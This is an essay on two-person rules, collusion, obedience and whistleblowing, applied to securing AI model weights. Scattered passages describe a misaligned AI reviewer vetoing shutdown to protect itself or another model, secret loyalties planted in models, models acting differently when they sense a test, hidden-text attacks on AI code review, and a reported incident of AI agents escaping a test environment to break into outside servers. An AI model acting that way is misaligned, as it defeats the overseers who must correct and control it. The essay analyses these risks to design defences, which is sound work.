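The two-person rule is best known from nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any task in a "no-lone zone". Both must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Being alone in the zone with an opportunity to tamper is a violation, even if the person touches nothing. The rules also separate duties by barring the people who install tamper-evident seals from storing and accounting for the spares.

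Launching a missile takes more than two people. Each launch control center has a crew of two officers, who must both authenticate a launch order before acting on it. During the Cold War, the two launch switches at one center were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys, according to the National Park Service. Together, the two officers send only one "launch vote", and a launch takes votes from two separate crews, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*.

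Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), at least two centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If a missile receives only one vote, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives other crews time to notice and cancel it. One of the two officers on duty may sleep, but both must be awake if, for example, the container holding the authentication codes is unlocked.

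The SL5 draft for AI companies requires two authorized people to be in the protected areas at all times. It also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the most capable models or on the cryptographic keys that protect them. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to enforce joint approval with split keys or approval software, and consider it especially important because of the limits of private vetting. Anthropic went further in an early post on security, calling for "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models.

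### How much a second person helps

Let *p* be the chance that a given person would misuse a power if they could. If two people's inclinations are independent, the chance that both would misuse it is *p*². For *p* = 0.01, requiring a second person cuts the chance of misuse from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

Colleagues are seldom independent. They may share a manager, a grievance or a political cause, and the same vetting has passed them both. The correlation, *r*, measures how closely their inclinations match, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. For a yes-or-no trait that each person has with probability *p*, a correlation of *r* adds *r* times the trait's variance, *p*(1 − *p*), to the chance that both have it:

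**chance that both would misuse it = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)**

| Correlation | Chance that both would misuse the power | If one would, chance that the other would |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 326 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second person makes misuse about three times less likely, instead of the 100 times less likely it would be if the two people were independent. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who guard model weights, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but it shows that choosing two people who differ can matter more than vetting each of them a little better.

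The size of the group matters too. Suppose 20 people can move the weights, and each would misuse that power with an independent probability of 0.01. If any of them could act alone, the chance that at least one would misuse it is 18 percent. If any two could act together, the chance that the group includes at least two such people is 1.7 percent, or about 1 in 59. That is much lower, but still far above the 1 in 10,000 chance that both members of a given pair would misuse it, because a thief can choose a partner from 19 colleagues. A company can prevent thieves from choosing their partners by having software pick the second person at random.

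Requiring a second person's approval also blocks more legitimate work. If each person wrongly refuses a proper request with probability *q*, and the two decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − *q*². For *q* = 0.01, about 20 of every 1,000 proper requests would be refused instead of 10. Most of these refusals would only cause delay, but one during a cyberattack could be dangerous. A company could therefore require two people to start a risky act, such as copying model weights, but let one person stop it. Missile crews have a similar arrangement, in which another launch center can cancel a lone vote to launch.

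### Collusion

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but working with a partner may change how people behave. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested this with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. The pairs played 20 rounds, and nobody could check their rolls.

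Honest pairs would have matched in about 17 percent of rounds on average, but the 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55 percent. Five first players reported a six every time, which was almost certainly a lie, and all five of their partners claimed a match in every round. Only five of the other 15 second players did the same. Seeing a partner lie so obviously may have encouraged second players to lie too.

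Experiments on bribery come closer to a real two-person rule, which many organizations call the four-eyes principle. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora 2011), a participant could offer money to an "official", who could return a favor that harmed outsiders. In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they still disagreed after a minute of online chat, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal. Corrupt deals succeeded 25 percent of the time with one official, 47 percent with two who each received as much as a single official would have, and 42 percent with two who had to split the bribe.

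If the officials had decided independently, two of them should have agreed to about 6 percent of deals (25 percent squared). Correlation alone can't explain the result either, because two people with vetoes could not have exceeded 25 percent even if their inclinations matched perfectly. Deciding together must have made officials more willing to take part, or made bribers better at persuading them. Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out that a lasting corrupt relationship would be profitable.

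Other evidence is mixed. Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found more corruption in groups than among individuals in both China and Germany, though German women were less corrupt in groups. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that another team repeated Weisel and Shalvi's main experiment and found a similar but smaller effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven preregistered studies that found no credible evidence that feeling committed to another person makes people more dishonest.

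These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for model weights. The players risked little and could not report each other, whereas an engineer who asks a colleague to help steal weights may go to prison if the colleague reports it. The results are more relevant to decisions that look like ordinary business, such as two executives approving a release that will raise the value of their shares.

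When Weisel and Shalvi paid the second player one euro regardless of what they reported, reported matches fell from 81.5 to 41.5 percent, still far more than honest players would report. The drop suggests that the person who approves a release should not earn a bonus from it. The two approvers should also decide before either learns the other's answer, so that one's dishonesty cannot encourage the other's.

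### Coercion and careless approval

Two honest people can fail if someone threatens them both. In the 2004 Northern Ireland bank robbery, opening the vault required two managers, so the gang threatened two families instead of one and took about £26.5 million. Threatening a second family was not much harder for criminals who had already planned a kidnapping. In the formula's terms, a single attacker can push the correlation close to 1.

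An AI company could make coercion harder by keeping its key-holders' names secret, placing them in different countries and choosing a different pair for each operation. Requiring a day's delay before any copy leaves the building would also give a hostage's colleagues time to notice that something is wrong. Key-holders could have a duress code, which appears to work but silently raises an alarm, though someone whose child is a hostage may be afraid to use it. A threshold scheme helps only partly, because if any two of five people can act, an attacker can choose the two who are easiest to threaten. Requiring all five would force the attacker to reach everyone, but one lost key could then lock the company out.

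Rubber-stamping, or approving without looking, is a more ordinary failure. Suppose the second person examines only one request in five and approves the rest. With *p* = 0.01 and independent inclinations, the chance of misuse is 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01), or about 1 in 125, barely better than the 1 in 100 chance with no second person. The company's records would still contain two approvals every time.

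Even attentive reviewers can all make the same mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. Three people had to approve the payment, and all three misunderstood the same settings in the bank's software. A fourth approver with the same training might not have caught the error.

AI companies are especially exposed to the risk that a second reviewer will miss a wrong act, because few people may understand a particular change to a model's training. The Air Force's requirement that both people be able to detect a wrong act would rule out a manager who approves code she can't follow. A company could test whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally sending them a harmless request that they should refuse. It would also have to keep the number of requests low, since someone who must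 approve 200 a day will soon stop reading them.

### When the second person only confirms the order

A two-person rule can also work as intended and still leave one person in control. For example, the president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the government first set down this policy in 1948 and reaffirmed it in 2024.

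To order a nuclear strike, the president chooses a war plan and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The secretary of defense or another official would then generally verify that the order came from him, according to Brookings (2020). This second person confirms only who gave the order and does not check whether it is right. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in an interview published by Ideastream Public Media (2017) that nobody can veto the decision and that the president can ignore the defense secretary completely.

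Senior officers can still advise the president. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he would join a conference to authenticate a nuclear launch order and make sure the president was "fully informed". But the Congressional Research Service notes that the president doesn't need the military's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Officers are bound to obey only legal orders, though the research service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal.

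The rules for missile crews prevent a launch that the president has not ordered, and they also make it hard to stop one that he has ordered. If one launch center tries to block an authorized launch, several others can override it.

The main argument for giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine in perhaps half that time, so the president might have less than 10 minutes to decide. Waiting for a second person's approval could mean losing the chance to respond. This argument is much weaker when no attack is under way and the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. A bill before Congress, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, would require a declaration of war in such cases.

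Speed is an even weaker argument for letting one person control an AI model. Most legitimate requests to copy weights or change what a model refuses to do can wait longer than 10 minutes. Yet a company's approval system could easily repeat the presidential arrangement. If a chief executive asks for a copy of the weights, an engineer may check only that the request is genuine and the form is complete before approving it. To be a real check, the engineer would need to know what the copy is for, have the authority to say no, and answer to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Even then, she might not refuse an improper request.

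### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits. This is a form of separation of duties, because people other than those who run the controls also judge them. How separate the duties are depends on who appoints the people in each layer. The last column of the table describes normal corporate practice, not terms of the accord.

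| Layer | Task | Who would normally appoint it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use | Managers who answer to the chief executive |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix problems | The chief executive, sometimes with the board's approval |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Company management or the board |
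| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure problems are fixed | The board, which shareholders elect |

A chief executive could therefore control the first two layers and influence the third. If each of the four layers has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious problem, and they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 10,000. If the chief executive can silence the first three, only the committee is left, and the chance of missing the problem rises to 1 in 10, assuming the committee can find out about it without the other layers' reports.

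The committee may also be less independent than it sounds. American stock exchanges mainly require that independent directors not work for the company or have important business ties to it, so directors chosen by a controlling founder, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can still qualify as independent.

Since 2002, American law has required a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, to appoint and oversee the auditor who examines its finances. AI companies could appoint and oversee safety auditors the same way. A regulator could go further by assigning the auditor and setting the fee, so that the auditor would not lose business by reporting bad news.

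Even with better appointments, the four layers would not amount to a two-person rule, because they monitor and report but no act requires their approval beforehand. A chief executive could order a secret copy of the weights without their approval. The controls also focus more on what models might do, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, than on what insiders might do with them. Monitoring a model's alignment might reveal a secret loyalty, but only if whoever planted it had not also influenced the tests.

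The accord is voluntary. Each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws, which could settle who appoints whom.

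### An AI system as the second key-holder

An AI system could be the second party to a decision. It could read every request in full, including long changes to training code, without getting bored. It has no family or career that someone could threaten, although a chief executive may be able to replace it.

That last weakness is serious because whoever owns the system may control both approvals. An executive who wants to copy the weights could give the first approval himself, then get the second by changing the AI reviewer's instructions, retraining it or replacing it with a more obedient version. The records would show two approvals even though one person controlled both. If the second approver were human, the executive would at least have to persuade or threaten someone who might tell others.

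The AI reviewer can fail in other ways. Two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so using both adds little. An insider could also trick the reviewer into approving a code change by hiding text in it. Thiergart and colleagues list such attacks on AI code review among the threats companies should prepare for. They also treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. If the reviewer and the model it protects came from the same training process, they might share those goals.

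A company could reduce the first problem by giving an outside body control of the reviewer. That body could choose the model, hold the only credentials that can change it and receive a copy of every decision. The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that can prove to a distant party what software they are running. With an extended version of this, the outside body could check that the company had not replaced the reviewer. Executives could still bypass the reviewer unless the system that holds the weights refused every request the reviewer had not approved, and they had no way to switch that requirement off.

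For now, adding an AI reviewer to two human approvers would be safer than replacing one of them. If each of the three wrongly refused 1 percent of proper requests, independently of the others, about 3 percent of proper requests would be refused. The company could send the AI reviewer's refusals to an outside person for a quick decision, so that a mistaken refusal could not block urgent work indefinitely. The AI reviewer should have no say over shutting down a model or restoring an earlier version, because a misaligned reviewer could use a veto to protect itself or another model.

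## Obedience or willingness to refuse

A two-person rule is useless if the second person would never say no. But an organization also needs people who carry out proper orders, especially in an emergency. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver called this conflict the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise.

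Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if the code doesn't reach them. Submarine crews that can launch without a code can still retaliate after an attack destroys the capital, but preventing an unauthorized launch then depends on their restraint. Choosing the crews involves the same conflict.

### Two errors and the trade between them

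An order is legitimate if it is lawful and comes from someone with the authority to give it. The person who receives an order can therefore err by refusing a legitimate order or by obeying an illegitimate one.

Suppose every order causes some amount of doubt in the person who receives it. Legitimate orders cause an average doubt of 0 and illegitimate ones an average of *d*, and in both cases the doubt varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The person refuses when the doubt exceeds a threshold, *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*, then:

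**chance of refusing a legitimate order = 1 − Φ(*t*)**

**chance of obeying an illegitimate order = Φ(*t* − *d*)**

| Judgment (*d*) | Threshold for refusing (*t*) | Legitimate orders refused | Illegitimate orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (1) | 2 | 2.3% | 84% |
| Poor (1) | 1 | 16% | 50% |
| Poor (1) | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| Good (3) | 2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| Good (3) | 1 | 16% | 2.3% |

Recruiting people who are readier to refuse lowers *t*, so they wrongly obey fewer orders but wrongly refuse more. Only a higher *d*, meaning a better ability to tell the two kinds of order apart, can reduce one error without increasing the other. Training, more information and time to ask questions could all raise *d*.

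The best threshold for refusing an order depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If obeying an illegitimate order would do 99 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, people should refuse whenever they think the chance that the order is illegitimate is above 1 percent. A missile crew that wrongly refuses during an attack could cause a disaster. An engineer who wrongly refuses to copy model weights usually causes a day's delay, so AI companies can accept staff who refuse much more readily than missile crews do.

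### What Hering, Arkhipov and Petrov decided

Three Cold War officers often serve as examples of people who refused, but none of them disobeyed an order to use a nuclear weapon.

Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and he wanted to know what safeguards made such an order lawful. He had flown rescue missions in Vietnam and was not objecting to nuclear weapons as such. The Air Force removed him from missile training and later discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. It argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being.

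The Air Force had a reason to remove Hering, since an officer who stops to think might miss the few minutes in which a launch is possible. But his question was a good one. The president alone can order a launch, so nobody could have given him a reassuring answer. Other trainees could also see what had happened to someone who asked, which would have made the force more obedient without improving its judgment.

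Vasily Arkhipov was aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba on October 27, 1962, when American ships dropped small practice charges to force it to the surface. Vadim Orlov, a communications specialist on board, recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, then mastered his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave the order. In the popular version, which comes mainly from Orlov's recollections but is more dramatic, three officers had to agree before firing and only Arkhipov voted no. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a different danger, when American aircraft fired near the surfaced submarine and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack.

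Arkhipov may well have helped prevent a nuclear war. But Savitsky had no order from Moscow to fire, so if Orlov is right, Arkhipov calmed a colleague who was about to exceed his authority.

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center in September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

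Petrov had no power to launch anything, and nobody had ordered him to. Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar evidence whatever he reported, though his judgment spared them a frightening decision during a tense period. He later said he had never been certain and put the odds of a real attack at about even. If the attack had been real, the same decision would have given his country less warning. His case is good evidence for putting people with technical knowledge and independent judgment in such jobs, but weaker evidence for choosing people who disobey.

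### What obedience experiments show

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested obedience at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest setting, 450 volts.

The result depended heavily on the situation. When two other "teachers", also actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers reached the end. No volunteer reached the end when two experimenters gave contradictory orders.

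For ethical reasons, Jerry Burger's partial replication (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the actor first demanded to be let out. Seventy percent of Burger's volunteers were willing to continue, compared with 82.5 percent at the same point in Milgram's version. Seeing one other person refuse made little difference in Burger's study, so Milgram's finding about defiant colleagues may not be reliable. Scores on an empathy questionnaire did not predict who would stop.

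Gina Perry and colleagues examined Milgram's records and reported in 2020 that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse, so his 65 percent obedience rate probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone. The volunteers were also strangers who spent an hour in a laboratory, whereas an engineer at an AI company has months to think but could lose a salary and colleagues by refusing.

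Two studies of nurses are closer to ordinary work. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" phone nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 of 22 were about to give it when a researcher stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and allowed the nurses to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give it. The studies were small and differed in several ways, but they suggest that knowing the work and being able to ask someone can matter more than a defiant personality. An AI company can train its staff and give them colleagues to consult without testing anyone's character.

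### The case for obedience and the case for refusal

Defenders of obedience point out that voters in a democracy can remove a leader who gives bad orders, but not an unelected officer or engineer who ignores good ones. Feaver argued in a later book that elected civilians have "the right to be wrong". In 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect nine Black students entering a white school. Some of the soldiers presumably disliked the mission, but the students' safety depended on them carrying it out. A person low in the hierarchy may also know too little to judge an order, and an enemy who expects crews to refuse may be less afraid to attack.

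Supporters of refusal reply that a coup can succeed overnight, before voters or courts can act. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building. A special forces commander later testified that the president had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, which the president denied. The soldiers did not remove them, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

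The arguments for obedience and for refusal apply to different orders. An officer who dislikes a lawful policy has good reason to obey, because other people can reverse the policy later. That reason no longer holds when the order would stop others from reversing it, as an order to arrest a parliament or give an AI model a secret loyalty could. Such orders are rare, so a company could ask staff to follow instructions they consider unwise and still expect them to refuse any that would stop people from overseeing its leaders.

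### Manifestly illegal orders

Military law takes a middle position. American service members must obey lawful orders and may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Following orders is not a defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the orders were unlawful.

In the Kafr Qasim massacre of 1956, Israeli border police shot nearly 50 Arab villagers who were returning from work and did not know about a new curfew. An Israeli court later gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order, saying that illegality flies over it like a black flag. Officers in some nearby villages had received the same instructions and killed nobody, so it was possible to recognize at the time that the order was unlawful.

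The rule works poorly when it is unclear whether an order is legal. After the United States began killing alleged drug smugglers at sea in September 2025, government lawyers called the strikes lawful and many outside experts called them murder. A service member could have cited the official legal advice for obeying, but would have risked a court-martial for refusing. That November, six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and President Trump accused the six of sedition. When the law is unclear, most people will probably obey, because punishment for refusing is quicker and more certain than punishment for obeying an illegal order.

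At an AI company, dangerous orders may look even more ordinary. An executive planting a secret loyalty could ask one engineer to add some documents to the training data, another to skip a test and a third to restrict a log. None of these requests is plainly illegal, and each engineer sees only one. In some cases, even the whole plan may be legal. The company could list acts that always need a written explanation and an outside approval, such as changing training data without a record. Engineers would only have to notice that the explanation was missing, which is much easier than judging the executive's intentions.

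### When leaders need fewer people

Refusal limits leaders only while they need other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can desert, strike or leak information. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. If AI systems can do these people's jobs and obey one person, that leader no longer has to persuade anyone to cooperate.

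The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse and raise the alarm. If a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.6 percent. If AI reduces the number to five people, that chance rises to 77 percent. Real conspirators choose sympathetic partners, so both figures are probably too low, but the difference between them would still be large. Using 100 copies of one AI model would not restore the protection, because copies tend to behave alike.

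Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen even if no one plans a coup at first. A company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers say this would reduce productivity. The chief executive can then tell the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models can pass the loyalty on to their successors, including models that armies later use. In a military version, developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority.

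A would-be ruler might not need to replace everyone, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Forethought also considers how a small group with exclusive access to the best models could use them to design weapons or break into military systems without employing anyone who might warn the public.

The proposed remedies would partly restore the ability to refuse by building it into AI systems. Developers would train the systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, secret loyalties or attempts to bypass security. Independent teams would test whether the systems refuse, and auditors would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Security would have to work even against senior executives, and several independent groups would have access to the most powerful capabilities. Governments would buy military AI from more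 than one supplier and ensure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove these protections first. They answer that a leader acting alone can't remove government oversight of a company, that protections become harder to remove once they work well, and that some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. This is more convincing for a chief executive than for a president, who directs much of the oversight. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use, which suggests that a government may also resist contract terms meant to restrain it.

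An AI system that can refuse also has an always/never problem. If its threshold for refusing is too low, it may block a lawful military operation, and a misaligned system could claim that its disobedience is principled. But developers can give a model thousands of simulated orders and count how often it wrongly refuses or wrongly obeys, which nobody can do with an officer. These counts are useful only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects signs of a test.

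Sharing powerful capabilities more widely also gives thieves and other misusers more people to target. All three dangers in the report depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. Until AI can replace the engineers and soldiers a plot would need, their willingness to refuse remains a constraint, and companies can still decide whether to protect it.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

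In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers and the company disagree about whether it dismissed them for being careless with secrets or for putting safety first.

Two of the three had helped investigate an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluation group OpenAI had asked to investigate.

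The first public allegation against the three fired safety researchers was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported this on October 1, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

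The researchers answered in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table combines the letter with their separate public statements.

| Researcher | Conduct apparently at issue | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation |
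| Balesni | Outside contacts about keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident |

All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

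According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

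Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because someone leaking secrets would want them, but so would anyone who cares about privacy. The deleted messages may also have included proof that the conversations were harmless. OpenAI's case against the researchers is hard to assess because it has not published the rules it says they broke or examples of how they broke them. It may have good reasons, since describing a leak can reveal the same secrets again. An independent reviewer could read the policies and surviving messages in private. The accounts of the three cases also differ enough that OpenAI could be right about one researcher and wrong about another.

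In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a document with the sensitive parts removed, and that he had earlier upset managers by sending the board a memo about poor security.

### What vetting for discretion would select

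Discretion can mean keeping secrets, or it can mean judging well who needs to know something. A vetting program that looked only for secrecy would probably have rejected Korbak, Wang and Balesni because it would have treated their contacts outside OpenAI as a risk. All three had worked on AI safety elsewhere, Balesni as a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research and Wang as a team leader at Britain's AI Security Institute. They had also worked with people at other companies on a paper about monitoring AI models.

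OpenAI presumably hired them partly because of those contacts, since a person who never spoke to outsiders would have been a poor liaison with METR. If OpenAI's allegations are true, stricter vetting would have prevented three breaches but deprived it of three experienced safety researchers. If the allegations are false, it would have excluded people who were doing their jobs. In both cases, the people who passed the vetting would be less likely to tell anyone about a dangerous order.

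Vetting for judgment would require different questions. An interviewer could describe an executive who wants to hide a bad test result from an outside evaluator, then ask the candidate whom they would tell, in what order, and what they would leave out. A good answer would start with the company's own channels and go outside the company only if those failed. Edward Snowden's admirers and critics could probably agree on that order, though not on whether internal channels had failed in his case. As in screening for dark traits, former colleagues' accounts of a real disagreement would be better evidence than rehearsed answers.

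Even excellent judgment can't replace written rules. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. This would help the company as much as its critics, because it could then show exactly which rule someone had broken. If Wang's account is accurate, her case may also discourage others from reporting their own mistakes, and every reliability program depends on such reports.

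### Protecting people who speak up

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better protection in an open letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on it, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

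The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Most existing laws protect people who report particular kinds of illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal. California's SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It might therefore not cover an engineer who expected a model to hurt 20 people.

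Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would instead protect staff who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, extending it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection, favor this standard and point out that federal employees have had a similar one for decades. Companies could object that the standard is so vague that a disgruntled employee could use it to justify almost any disclosure. Courts could reject weak excuses because the belief must be reasonable, but only after a dispute that both sides would rather avoid.

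Such a law probably would not have decided the OpenAI dispute. Grassley's bill mainly covers reports to the government and inside the company, whereas much of this dispute concerns conversations with private safety groups. The researchers also describe what they did as ordinary work, not whistleblowing. According to Constantin, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman on October 29 to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Such a promise would need exceptions for information such as model weights and security flaws, and it would be hard to decide where those exceptions end.

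Some people resign instead. In September 2026 a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Resigning lets a person speak more freely, and may persuade the public more than an internal memo would. But if the four members of a 20-person team who would refuse an improper order all resign in protest, nobody will be left to refuse when an executive gives that order the next year. A law or contract that lets people refuse an order and keep their jobs therefore protects the public by keeping such people on the team, which a generous exit package does not do.

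## Rotation, term limits and selection by lot

A law can protect people who refuse improper orders, but an organization still needs such people in the right posts. Rotation, term limits and selection by lot are based on the assumption that nobody can reliably identify them, so these measures limit how long anyone holds power and how easily others can predict who will hold it next.

- Rotation moves people between posts at set intervals. Customs services, for example, move officers from one office to another, according to U4, an anti-corruption research center. It mainly addresses collusion, because corrupt partners can't count on dealing with each other again.
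- A term limit fixes how long someone may hold a post. It addresses entrenchment, in which a leader stays long enough to fill an organization with allies. It also leaves less time for value drift.
- Sortition fills an office by lot from a pool of eligible people. It addresses self-selection, since the people who try hardest to get power may be the ones who would misuse it, including some with dark traits.

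### Athens and Venice

Athens combined short terms with selection by lot in the fourth century BC. According to Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution*, the city filled nearly all its routine offices by lot. A citizen could serve twice on the Council of Five Hundred, but only once in any other civilian post. The president of the council's presiding committee kept the state seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the treasure and public records. He had the shortest term, a night and a day, and could not serve again.

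All Athenian officials had to pass a scrutiny before taking office. Examiners asked the nine archons, the leading magistrates, who their parents were and whether they treated them well, paid their taxes and had served on required military campaigns. Anyone could then accuse the candidate before the vote. These questions tested citizenship and conduct, but not skill. When officials left office, auditors checked their accounts, and a jury could make an embezzler repay ten times the sum.

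The Athenians elected their generals and a few financial officials instead of choosing them by lot, because they thought skill mattered most in those posts. They also let people hold military posts any number of times.

Choosing officials by lot did not end corruption in Athens. Local districts once filled some offices by lot, but Aristotle reports that the districts sold these offices, so the city moved most of the draws to the larger tribes. Athens also used a lot to choose the man who hung up the jurors' tickets, because someone who always did the job might learn to tamper with the jury draw.

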